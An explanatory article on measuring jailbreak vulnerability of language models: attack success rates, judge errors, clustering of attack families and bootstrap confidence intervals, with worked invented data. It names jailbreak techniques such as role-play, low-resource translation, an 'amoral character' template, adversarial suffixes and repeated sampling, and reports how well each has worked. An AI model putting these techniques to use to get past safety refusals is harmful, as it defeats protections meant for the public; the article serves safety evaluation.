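# What a Hundred Attack Scripts Can and Cannot Show About a Model's Vulnerability

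## What an attack script is and why scripts come in groups

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a malicious attacker does. With large language models, it mostly means trying to make a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as a working phishing email or directions for building a weapon. Testers first did this by hand and described what they found. Many now run a fixed collection of attacks, called a red-team benchmark, against several models, count the successes, and take the counts as evidence that one model is safer than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this shift from qualitative probing to numbers and argues that the numbers often fail to support the comparisons people base on them. Part of the problem is that many benchmarks hold only one to a few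 hundred attacks, many of which are close variants of each other.

### From a harmful request to a success rate

A benchmark starts with *base requests*, the harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. One in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) asks for a phishing email to steal login details. Such requests usually fail when they are worded plainly. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) found that eight models with downloadable weights gave unsafe responses to unmodified harmful prompts 11.08% of the time.

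To do better, an attacker adds an *attack technique*, a way of wrapping or rewording the request to get the model to comply. The attacker may set up a role-play, translate the request into a language with little training data, encode it as a string of characters, or append an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's". In the MLCommons tests, techniques like these raised the unsafe share to 18.65%. The technique is separate from the request, so an attacker can use the same role-play for requests about weapons or hate speech, and can try many techniques on the same request.

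An *attack script* is the finished product: a fixed prompt, or a fixed sequence of prompts, that testers send unchanged to every model. It is one item of the benchmark, as a question is one item of an exam. The model returns a response, and a *judge* decides whether that response counts as a successful attack. The judge can be a person, a rule that searches for refusal phrases, or another language model. The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the share of scripts that the judge marks as successes. If yᵢ is 1 when script i succeeds and 0 when it fails, then for n scripts

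ASR = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) follows the same steps. It generates test cases, collects the model's completions, classifies each one and takes the average. The result depends on how many attempts each script gets and on which judge classifies the completions. For attacks that translate requests into low-resource languages, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 96.0% when the judge is a keyword rule and 2.7% when it is a language model.

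Papers use different terms for the same things, which makes the literature harder to read. A base request is called a "behavior" in HarmBench and JailbreakBench, a "seed prompt" in the MLCommons benchmark, and a "forbidden prompt" in Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A script is called a "test case" in some papers and a "jailbroken prompt" in others.

### How big the benchmarks are

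JailbreakBench has 100 base requests in ten categories of misuse. Of these, 55 are original and 45 come from earlier collections, including 27 from HarmBench and a related competition. Two benchmarks with different names can therefore share some requests, which makes agreement between their results weaker confirmation than it looks.

*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) also has 100 handwritten items, 20 for each of five areas of harm. It applies no attack technique, so each script is just a base request. Vidgen and colleagues tested 15 models and had three trained annotators label the responses. Two models, Llama 2 (13B) and Claude 2.1, gave no unsafe response. Vidgen and colleagues caution that finding no risk with this test does not mean those models have none.

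HarmBench is larger, with 400 text requests and another 110 that include images. StrongREJECT has 313. Most of the earlier evaluations that Mazeika and colleagues surveyed had fewer than 100 distinct requests. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) used larger collections, one of 1,000 items and another of 5,694. But they point out that many items in a typical pool test similar behavior and give overlapping information, so the item count alone is a poor guide to how much a benchmark can establish.

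### Why scripts resemble each other

A tester who puts ten base requests through ten techniques gets 100 scripts from only 20 ideas. Benchmarks grow in much the same way. The MLCommons team started from 264 seed prompts and 12 attacks. Combining every prompt with every attack would give 3,168 scripts. *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark for models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, has 110 unique harmful behaviors and a further 330 augmented ones. A single technique can also produce many scripts if its settings are varied. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran 100 HarmBench requests under 36 settings of one attack, collecting 3,600 responses per model.

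This matters mainly because scripts that share a technique are usually far from independent. Scripts are independent if, once you know the model's overall success rate, the outcome of one doesn't help you predict the outcome of another.

In an extreme case from JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues combined all 100 of their requests with one popular hand-written template, which tells the model to play an amoral character called AIM. The template succeeded on 90% of the requests against Vicuna, an open model from 2023, and on none against Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched its models against this template because it was so well known. If so, the hundred failures against GPT-4 all reflect that one patch and are poor evidence that GPT-4 was hard to attack. A different attack, which searches by trial and error for a suffix that works, succeeded against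 GPT-4 on 78% of the same requests.

Scripts can also resemble each other in what they ask for. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a popular collection that a language model generated, ask for bomb-making instructions. A developer who trains a model hard on that one subject will improve its result on all 24.

An *attack family* is a group of scripts that share a technique, a template or an author, so their outcomes tend to agree. The definition includes authors because human-guided attacks often recycle fixed patterns, as Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defenses. When scripts are more strongly linked by a shared request, as the bomb prompts are, it makes sense to group them by request instead. Ordinary language-model tests also contain related questions. Several may depend on one reading passage, or one question may appear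 in several translations, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats both as cases of correlated questions.

Writing scripts in families is a reasonable design choice. *Application*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, compares two ways to divide 50 hours of testing: 50 people for an hour each across many kinds of attack, or five experts for ten hours each on a single kind. The wide search covers more of what an attacker might try, while the narrow one produces harder attacks that can reveal differences between strong models. A tester who writes ten variants of one technique gets useful information about how reliably that technique works. But an analyst would be wrong to count the ten variants as ten separate pieces of evidence about attacks in general.

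### Samples, populations and error bars

A *sample* is the set of cases someone has observed. Here, the sample is the benchmark's scripts and their outcomes against a given model. A success rate of 30% on 100 scripts is a fact about that sample.

The *population* is the larger set of cases that the sample stands for. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions of a test as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions that the testers could have asked. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, likewise treats the score as a noisy estimate of a population quantity. The assumption of random draws is untrue but acceptable for exam-like questions. It needs more care for attacks, because testers pick the ones they know, or the ones that worked last year, rather than drawing at random from all possible attacks.

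The *standard error* is the typical distance between the rate in a sample and the rate in the population, if chance alone decides which scripts are in the sample. For n independent scripts and an observed rate p, the usual estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 scripts and a rate of 30%, this is 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many scripts. If the scripts are related, the true standard error is usually larger than this formula gives. Miller found that accounting for groups sometimes more than tripled the standard error on existing language-model tests.

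A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval runs from about two standard errors below the observed rate to about two above it. For a rate of 30% on 100 independent scripts, that is roughly 21% to 39%. Over many repeated samples, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the population rate. The interval accounts only for chance in which scripts were sampled. An unreliable judge, or a population different from the one the reader has in mind, can make the whole interval too high or too low.

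### A hundred invented scripts

In a fictional example, two models, A and B, face the same 100 scripts, ten from each of ten attack families. Each script gets one attempt against each model.

| Attack family | Scripts | Successes against A | Successes against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
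| 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **30** | **20** |

The attack success rate is 30% against A and 20% against B. A leaderboard would put B ahead, but that ranking looks less solid when the results are split by family. Families 2 and 3 account for nine of the ten percentage points between the models. The other 80 scripts succeed 16 times against A and 15 times against B, and in family 9, more scripts succeed against B than against A.

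Because both models met the same scripts, it is also possible to line up the outcomes script by script:

| | Succeeds against B | Fails against B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds against A** | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| **Fails against A** | 4 | 66 | 70 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two models had the same outcome on 82 of the scripts, and in most of those cases the attack failed. They differed on the other 18, of which 14 worked only on A and 4 worked only on B.

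Whether the 30 and the 20 show that model B is safer depends on which attacks the question is about. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish a description of the attacks that someone ran from an inference about a wider population. When attacks come in families, there are two possible wider populations, so the question has three versions, and each needs a different analysis.

1. **How did the models do on these scripts?** Counting is enough. The attacks succeeded 30 times against A and 20 times against B, and the choice of scripts adds no uncertainty, because the question concerns no others.
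2. **How would they do on more scripts from these same families?** Now the ten scripts in each family are a sample of the variants that someone could write with that technique, while the ten families themselves stay fixed. The analysis has to estimate how much the results would move with ten fresh variants of each.
3. **How would they do on new families?** This is often what a buyer or a regulator wants to know, since attackers are free to invent techniques. The families are now the sample. The analysis has to work from the spread between them, which here runs from no successes to nine, and for that purpose the benchmark holds ten observations per model and not a hundred.

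## Stating what is being compared: threat model, attempts and judge

A comparison of two models needs to define which attacks it covers, how many attempts each script gets and what counts as success. If the number of attempts or the standard for success differs between the models, adding more scripts won't make the comparison fair.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the problem by analogy with a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors care about these figures because they estimate survival among future patients. The quantity a figure is meant to estimate is its *estimand*. If the trial had compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one, the estimands would differ, and enrolling more patients would not make the comparison useful. Chouldechova and colleagues found the equivalent mistake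 in well-cited red-teaming papers.

### The threat model

To pin down the estimand, Chouldechova and colleagues use what they call a *probabilistic threat model*. It has three parts:

- a success criterion *s*, which settles whether a response to a given request really is undesirable;
- a distribution of goals *D*, which describes the harmful requests that attackers might make and how common each one is;
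- conditions *C*, which cover the attacker's methods, resources and knowledge.

The estimand, α, is the probability that a request drawn from D, attacked under conditions C, gets a response that meets criterion s. Because α can't be observed directly, a benchmark estimates it with the attack success rate, using a finite list of requests in place of D and a judge in place of s. With fixed scripts, it is simplest to think of one distribution over scripts, each of which pairs a request with a technique.

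On this view, a comparison of two success rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions, neither of which a confidence interval helps to establish. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two estimands are worth comparing. *Measurement validity* means that the observed rates measure those estimands.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on what counts as success. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 human-written attacks against 14 models acting as payment agents in a simulated bank. Under one set of rules, which allowed payments to a single approved recipient, the agents requested a payment in 79.4% of 34,972 runs, and nearly all the requests named that recipient. The agents sent money to a forbidden recipient in only 25 runs, or 0.07%. Counting every payment request as a successful attack would therefore make the agents look far more vulnerable than counting only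 forbidden transfers.

The conditions of a comparison include the system prompt, the sampling settings and the maximum response length. They also include the model used to develop the attack scripts, which is easy to overlook. If testers try scripts on model A and keep the ones that work, those scripts will tend to work better against A than against model B. Model B might do just as badly against scripts developed on it.

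It also matters whether "the model" includes its provider's filters. In Uchibeke's tests, such filters blocked 582 runs before the prompt reached the model, 538 of them for GPT-6 Astra. Counting these runs as failed attacks makes sense if the question is about the product, but not if it is about the underlying model.

### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a script can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Suppose a script succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so the probability of at least one success is

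1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

The chance that a script works at least once grows quickly with the number of attempts, K. A script that works on average once in a hundred attempts has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392.

The effect on a benchmark depends on how the successes are spread over the scripts. Against invented model C, every script has a 10% chance of success on each attempt. Against invented model D, a tenth of the scripts always succeed and the rest never do.

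| Attempts per script | Expected rate against C | Expected rate against D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 10% |

With one attempt per script, the two models look the same. With 20, C looks almost defenseless. The ranking can even reverse between one attempt and 20. If 15% of scripts always succeeded against D, D would look worse than C at one attempt and far better at 20. The right number of attempts depends on the attacker. One might be banned after a single suspicious message, while another can run a downloaded model all night. D has its own weakness, since an attacker who learns which scripts work against it can rely on them every time.

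A benchmark with one attempt per script can't distinguish C from D, and the invented results for models A and B have the same limitation. Running each script several times would help. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests reporting how the success probabilities are distributed over the prompts, because that distribution determines the success rate for any number of attempts.

Published comparisons have gone wrong by giving attacks different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their attack method, Generation Exploitation, had a success rate of 0.89 against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for the established method GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues worked out from the description of the experiment that Generation Exploitation had 392 attempts at each request, with eight responses under each of 49 sampling settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising response.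 GCG had one attempt. The two success rates therefore estimate different things and don't show which method is better. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts as well.

Huang and colleagues had also concluded that some sampling settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment and found that the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings. But the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature, the setting that controls randomness. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from practically no chance to a small one, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 attempts.

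This raises the question of how much elaborate attacks add to simply repeating a request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at high temperature. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one response as a success. Chu and colleagues, who compiled those requests, had tested 17 attack methods on the same model with about 50 attempts each. Their best method reached 88%, and most were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is weak evidence that the best method works better than repetition. Anyone who claims that an attack is effective over many attempts should first show that it succeeds more often than repeating the unaltered request.

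### Requests that are not harmful

The 160 requests have another problem. Chu and colleagues wrote them to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, in 16 categories. Yet a single unaltered attempt succeeded 31% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% of the time against Vicuna 7B, with rates as high as 94% in some categories. Rates this high mean that either the models were remarkably unsafe or something was wrong with the requests.

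Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, clearly would not for two, and was borderline for the other seven. Several only ask whether the model *can* do something that the policy forbids. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 0.80 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the political category, despite OpenAI's explicit ban, but answering a harmless question is not a failure.

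When harmless requests are scored as attacks, they count against the more helpful model in a comparison. A model that refuses to discuss any sensitive subject, on the other hand, will have a low attack success rate without being any better at recognizing attacks. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends including some benign requests to detect this kind of blanket refusal.

### When the judge makes mistakes

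Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The *true-positive rate*, TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. The *false-positive rate*, FPR, is the share of real failures that the judge wrongly marks as successes. If the true success rate is α, real successes contribute TPR·α to the observed rate and real failures contribute FPR·(1 − α). On average, then,

ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

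Solving for α gives the correction:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. It requires the judge to be better than chance, meaning its TPR is larger than its FPR.

In the invented data, the judge marked 30 of 100 scripts as successes against A and 20 against B. Suppose a check against human labels shows that the judge catches 90% of real successes for both models, but has a false-positive rate of 0.15 on A's responses and 0.02 on B's. Perhaps A tends to open with a friendly sentence before it declines, and the judge mistakes this for compliance. The corrected rates are

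A: (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 20.0%

B: (0.20 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 20.5%.

The ten-point gap disappears once false alarms are removed, because they made up about 12 of the 30 successes against A but only one or two of the 20 against B.

In families 6 to 10, the judge marked only 2 of A's 50 responses as successes. If it wrongly flagged 15% of A's failures in every family, it should have marked seven or eight. Most of the false alarms would therefore have to be in the other families, so an analyst who wanted corrected rates for each family would need the judge's error rates for each one. Such uneven error rates are plausible in real data, because some techniques produce garbled responses that confuse judges.

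A judge can be equally accurate on both models and still bias the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The expected observed rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successful attacks on the first model and raises more false alarms on the second.

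Multiple attempts make false alarms more likely. If a judge has a false-positive rate of 2% and its errors are independent, a model that never complies still has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 attempts. False alarms may account for some of the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues got from plain repetition. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, concluded that judge errors account for much of the apparent success of an attack that can make up to 10,000 attempts per request.

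### How much judges differ between models

Automated judges vary a lot in accuracy. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four of them with the majority view of human labelers on 596 responses. A classifier built to judge jailbreaks caught 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged were harmless. Three general-purpose language models flagged few harmless responses but caught only 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful ones.

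Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found a large error in the other direction. They trained 150 small models and checked their judge against their own labels for a sample of responses to jailbreak prompts. The judge counted 54.9% of the responses as compliance, compared with 29.7% under the human labels. It caught nearly all the real compliance, but these figures imply that it also flagged about 37% of the responses that did not comply.

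Judges probably make different errors on different models, which can reverse the direction of a measured gap. Errors that were the same on every model would usually distort only its size. Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four models under five attacks. They found that judge accuracy depended on both the model and the attack, and was on average only slightly better than chance. That average is probably too pessimistic for ordinary use, because people labeled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that are easy to classify. But errors on flagged responses still matter, because those responses determine the success rate.

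Changing the judge can even reverse which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose attack succeeded on 24% of requests against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a simple rule judged the responses. With a ChatGPT judge, the success rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

These differences are hard to measure precisely. Chang and colleagues labeled 1,200 responses from 15 models. Their estimates of the judge's accuracy ranged from 78% to 95% depending on the model, but the intervals overlapped so much that they drew no conclusion about whether accuracy really differed between models. A separate correction for each model would have rested on only 20 to 24 labels, so they applied the same corrections to all the models. This is sensible with so few labels, but it leaves any error specific to one model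 uncorrected.

Testers can sometimes do without a judge if a record shows whether an attack succeeded, though benchmarks for harmful text have no such record. Uchibeke read the outcome from the record of executed transfers, then used that record to check two judge models. One found 99.1% of the confirmed outcomes and the other 64.4%.

### How many human labels a correction needs

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how uncertainty about the judge carries over into the corrected rate. With n independent scripts, m₁ human-labeled successes and m₀ human-labeled failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

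[ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

The first term is the ordinary sampling error. The other two come from estimating the judge's error rates, and the division makes all three larger when the judge is poor. For model A, with 100 labeled successes and 100 labeled failures, the standard error rises from 4.6 to 7.2 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for a 95% interval less than 0.1 wide. It assumes unlimited judged responses, a true-positive rate of 0.9, a false-positive rate of 0.3 and an observed rate of 0.3. This is a favorable case because the corrected rate is zero, so the interval has only one side. If the observed rate were 0.5, the formula above would give an interval about 0.21 wide with 200 labels, and narrowing it to 0.1 would take nearly 900. A comparison needs labels for each model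 because the judge may treat the models differently.

With only 100 scripts, it is easier to have people label every response. Two models with one attempt per script produce 200 responses, and labeling them takes no more work than calibrating the judge for one model. It also removes the need to correct for the judge's errors. An automated judge becomes useful when there are many models, many attempts or thousands of scripts, but it still has to be fairly accurate. Lee and colleagues compare using a fixed number of human labels to calibrate a judge with using them to estimate the rate directly. If the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, calibration can give the better estimate only when that accuracy is above about 85%, and the judge has to be even more accurate when the true rate is far from 50%.

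When labeling everything is too expensive, the analyst can label a random sample of each model's responses. *Prediction-powered inference* takes the judge's success rate on all the responses and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's labels in the sample. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, provides software for this, which reports results only with at least 15 human labels. Arawjo also warns against running significance tests on raw judge scores, even when the judge's labels closely match human ones. More data reduces the random error but not the bias, so with enough data a small bias toward one model can look like a significant difference.

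The random sample matters because, as Lee and colleagues show, prediction-powered inference gives biased results if real successes are more common in the labeled set than in the test. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works in that case, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both sets. Neither method makes it safe to use error rates measured on another model. The sample also has to include responses that the judge marked as failures, because otherwise no one can tell how many successes the judge missed.

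Human labelers also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if analysts treat imperfect human labels as the truth, they measure how often the judge agrees with the labelers rather than how often it is right. In one of Chang and colleagues' checks, two labelers sorted 1,200 responses into four categories and initially disagreed on 332. They discussed and resolved these disagreements before looking at the judge's answers, which is good practice. Labelers should also not know which model wrote a response.

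### Searching for failures

Much red teaming doesn't need any of this, because its purpose is to find failures. One response with working instructions for a weapon proves that a model can produce them, whether it took one attempt or 392. Testers looking for failures should change the attack after every refusal, follow hunches and concentrate on whatever seems to be working. Their findings give the developer failures to fix and add new attack families to the next benchmark. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt this kind of work from their criticism.

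Turning the results of a search into a rate is a problem because the number of successes depends on how hard people looked and where. In Uchibeke's data, the 140 forbidden transfers came from only 24 of 790 attacker sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. For someone fixing the system, those 67 may count as one discovery.

### What to write down first

An analyst who wants to compare models should settle the following points before running any scripts. The entries on the right would suit a comparison of A and B. If an entry has to change after the results are in, the analyst should report the results under both versions.

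| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Attacks from new families succeed less often against B than against A |
| Success criterion | The response gives specific help with the harmful request; general background does not count |
| Base requests | Two reviewers agree that answering each request would violate the written policy |
| Scripts | Ten scripts from each of ten families, written without access to A or B; all stay in the analysis |
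| Conditions | Named model versions, same system prompt, temperature and response limit, provider filters switched on |
| Attempts | One per script for each model |
| Judge | Two people label all 200 responses without knowing which model wrote them; a third settles disagreements |
| Difference that matters | Five percentage points |

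## Putting error bars on one model's success rate

Of the 100 attack scripts, 30 succeeded against model A. That 30% success rate is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way for more scripts from the same ten families, and by about 25 points for families nobody has tested yet. The calculations below assume that people labeled every response correctly.

### Resampling scripts one at a time

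The bootstrap finds a standard error by simulation. The analyst draws new samples from the data already in hand and sees how much the result moves. The *naive bootstrap* draws individual scripts:

1. Write the 100 outcomes against A on slips of paper, 30 marked 1 and 70 marked 0.
2. Draw a slip, note the outcome and put the slip back. Do this 100 times.
3. Compute the success rate of the 100 draws.
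4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 10,000.
5. Take the standard deviation of the 10,000 rates as the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

For A, the bootstrap gives a standard error of 4.6 points and an interval of 21% to 39%, the same as the textbook formula. This agreement doesn't make the interval more trustworthy, because both methods assume that the scripts are independent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average of many scores.

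*PersistBench* (2026), a test of when models should disregard what they remember about a user, is unusually explicit that its naive bootstrap assumes the entries are independent and represent the wider domain. Several responses to the same prompt would not be independent, so the paper resamples prompts and keeps the responses to each one together.

The naive bootstrap treats the scripts as if they were picked one by one from a large pool of attacks. A new benchmark picked this way might have 14 scripts from family 1 and six from family 2. Testers rarely build red-team benchmarks like this, because they usually write scripts in families.

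If the ten families are fixed and only the scripts within them are a sample, the analyst should draw ten scripts with replacement from each family. This keeps the number per family constant and lowers the standard error from the naive bootstrap's 4.6 points to about 3.4. If the families are themselves a sample, even 4.6 points is far too small.

### Resampling whole families

The *cluster bootstrap* changes step 2. The analyst draws ten families with replacement and keeps all ten scripts of each. One resample might contain family 1 three times and family 2 not at all. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests how well models protect people from social engineering, resamples 20 families of scenarios this way, keeping every variant with its family.

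Miller gives a formula that needs no simulation. It starts from the naive variance and adds a term for each pair of scripts in the same family:

SE² = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the outcomes (0 or 1) of two different scripts in the same family, s̄ is the overall success rate, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. A pair adds a positive amount when both scripts succeed or both fail, and a negative amount when they differ. For A the sum is 85, which adds 0.0085 to the naive variance of 0.0021. The square root of the total gives a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, and the cluster bootstrap gives the same result.

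When the families are all the same size, a simpler way to get the standard error is to treat each family's success rate as one observation. This gives ten numbers: 90%, 80%, 60%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 10% and three zeros. Their standard deviation is 34.3 points, and dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 10.9 points. This is slightly larger than the 10.3 from Miller's formula, which in effect divides by ten where the usual standard deviation divides by nine. With thousands of clusters the difference would be negligible.

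### The design effect

The variance of A's success rate is 5.6 times as large with clustering as without it (10.9² against 4.6²). This ratio is the *design effect*. Dividing 100 scripts by 5.6 gives an *effective sample size* of about 18, so for new families, an estimate from A's 100 scripts is about as precise as one from 18 independent scripts.

The design effect depends on how many scripts a family holds and how closely their outcomes agree. Suppose each outcome has variance σ², and any two scripts in the same family have correlation ρ, called the *intraclass correlation*. The sum of m outcomes in a family has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the family's average:

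[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Without correlation, the variance of a family's mean would be σ²/m. Correlation multiplies that variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and averaging over several independent families leaves this factor unchanged. For A, m is 10 and the design effect is 5.6, so ρ is (5.6 − 1)/9, or about 0.5.

Even a weak correlation matters when families are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to prompts built from templates. With a correlation of only 0.1, ten prompts per template nearly double the variance, and 25 multiply it by 3.4. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups questions into 14 school and university subjects, with about 859 questions in each. The median correlation was only 0.001, but that nearly doubled the variance of the difference between two models.

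Adding more scripts from the same family also has a limited benefit. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) shows that observations in a single cluster, however many there are, can't be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones. At a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, that is two independent scripts per family. Model A's ten families are already worth 18 independent scripts, and adding more scripts to them could never raise that much above 20.

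Adding new families lowers the standard error much more than adding scripts to existing ones. If the correlation within families stayed the same, writing 100 scripts for each of the ten families would take ten times as many scripts and lower the standard error only from 10.9 to about 10.4 points. Spreading just 100 scripts over 20 families would lower it to about 8 points, and over 50 families to less than 6.

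### How much clustering has mattered in practice

The closest published case to a set of attack scripts is probably *EU-Agent-Bench*, a test by Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) of whether AI agents break European Union law while carrying out ordinary requests. People wrote 60 requests, and a language model produced nine variations of each by changing names, numbers and phrasing. For six of the seven models, clustering the 600 versions by original request made the intervals 2.5 to 3 times as wide. GPT-4.1 acted legally 49.5% of the time, with an interval of 45.7% to 53.2% before clustering and 40.2% to 58.8% after it. (The seventh model has the same interval printed twice, which looks like a slip.)

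The effect of clustering ranges from small to large across benchmarks. The tripled standard error that Miller found came from one reading test. On another, clustering multiplied the standard error by only 1.10, and on a set of math problems that each appear in several languages, by 1.88. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, compared research proposals from four models. Resampling their 200 topics instead of the 1,200 comparisons made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, and the ranking of the models stayed the same in every resample. The effect was largest in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which generated about 45 questions from each of its rules for industrial maintenance. The intraclass correlation was about 0.9, and accounting for clustering widened an interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

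Model A's ratio of 2.4 is therefore unremarkable. Because of this range, an analyst has to estimate the correction factor from the data at hand rather than borrow one from another benchmark.

### Why ten families strain the cluster methods too

Clustering fixes the largest error, but the usual formulas assume many clusters. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, that clustered standard errors can be unreliable in small samples and that tests based on them may reject true hypotheses far too often.

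The standard error is itself a rough estimate because it comes from only ten families. Leaving out family 1 would lower A's success rate from 30% to 23%, and leaving out a family with no successes would raise it to 33%. The standard correction replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one from the t distribution, which allows for an uncertain standard error. For ten families (nine degrees of freedom), the multiplier is 2.26, and A's interval runs from about 5% to 55%.

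A related problem is that the cluster bootstrap draws only from the ten observed families, so no resample can contain a family that works better than the best of those ten. The bootstrap's spread is also slightly too small, for the same reason that Miller's formula gives 10.3 points instead of 10.9. Running 100,000 resamples instead of 10,000 fixes neither problem.

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend also using the *wild cluster bootstrap* in most analyses. To test whether the true rate could be 60%, the analyst subtracts 60% from each family's rate and flips the signs of the ten differences at random. If the observed average difference is farther from zero than nearly all the averages produced by flipping, 60% is implausible. Ten families allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of signs, so a computer can check them all. For A, the rates that the test does not reject at the 5% level range from 5%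 to about 57%. The test assumes that a family's rate is as likely to be a given distance above the true average as the same distance below it, which is doubtful when three of the families are at zero.

Twenty clusters can still be a small sample. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) clustered its results by 22 tasks, and one of its robustness checks was only marginally significant under the strictest method for small numbers of clusters.

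### What simulations say about coverage

An interval's *coverage* is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured coverage on simulated benchmarks with known success rates. They drew 100 true rates and generated 200 data sets from each, at sizes from 3 to 100 questions. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors when a sample is large.

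With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, largely removes this modest shortfall. Without accounting for families, A's Wilson interval is 22% to 40%, close to the usual interval of 21% to 39%. At a success rate of 30%, ignoring the families is a far more serious mistake than using the usual interval.

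When Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions, neither the ordinary interval nor Miller's clustered one had the right coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian method, built on a *beta-binomial* model, had the right coverage at every sample size. In this model, each family has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate θ. A second number, d, controls how closely the rates cluster around θ. The intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d), so a small d means the families differ widely.

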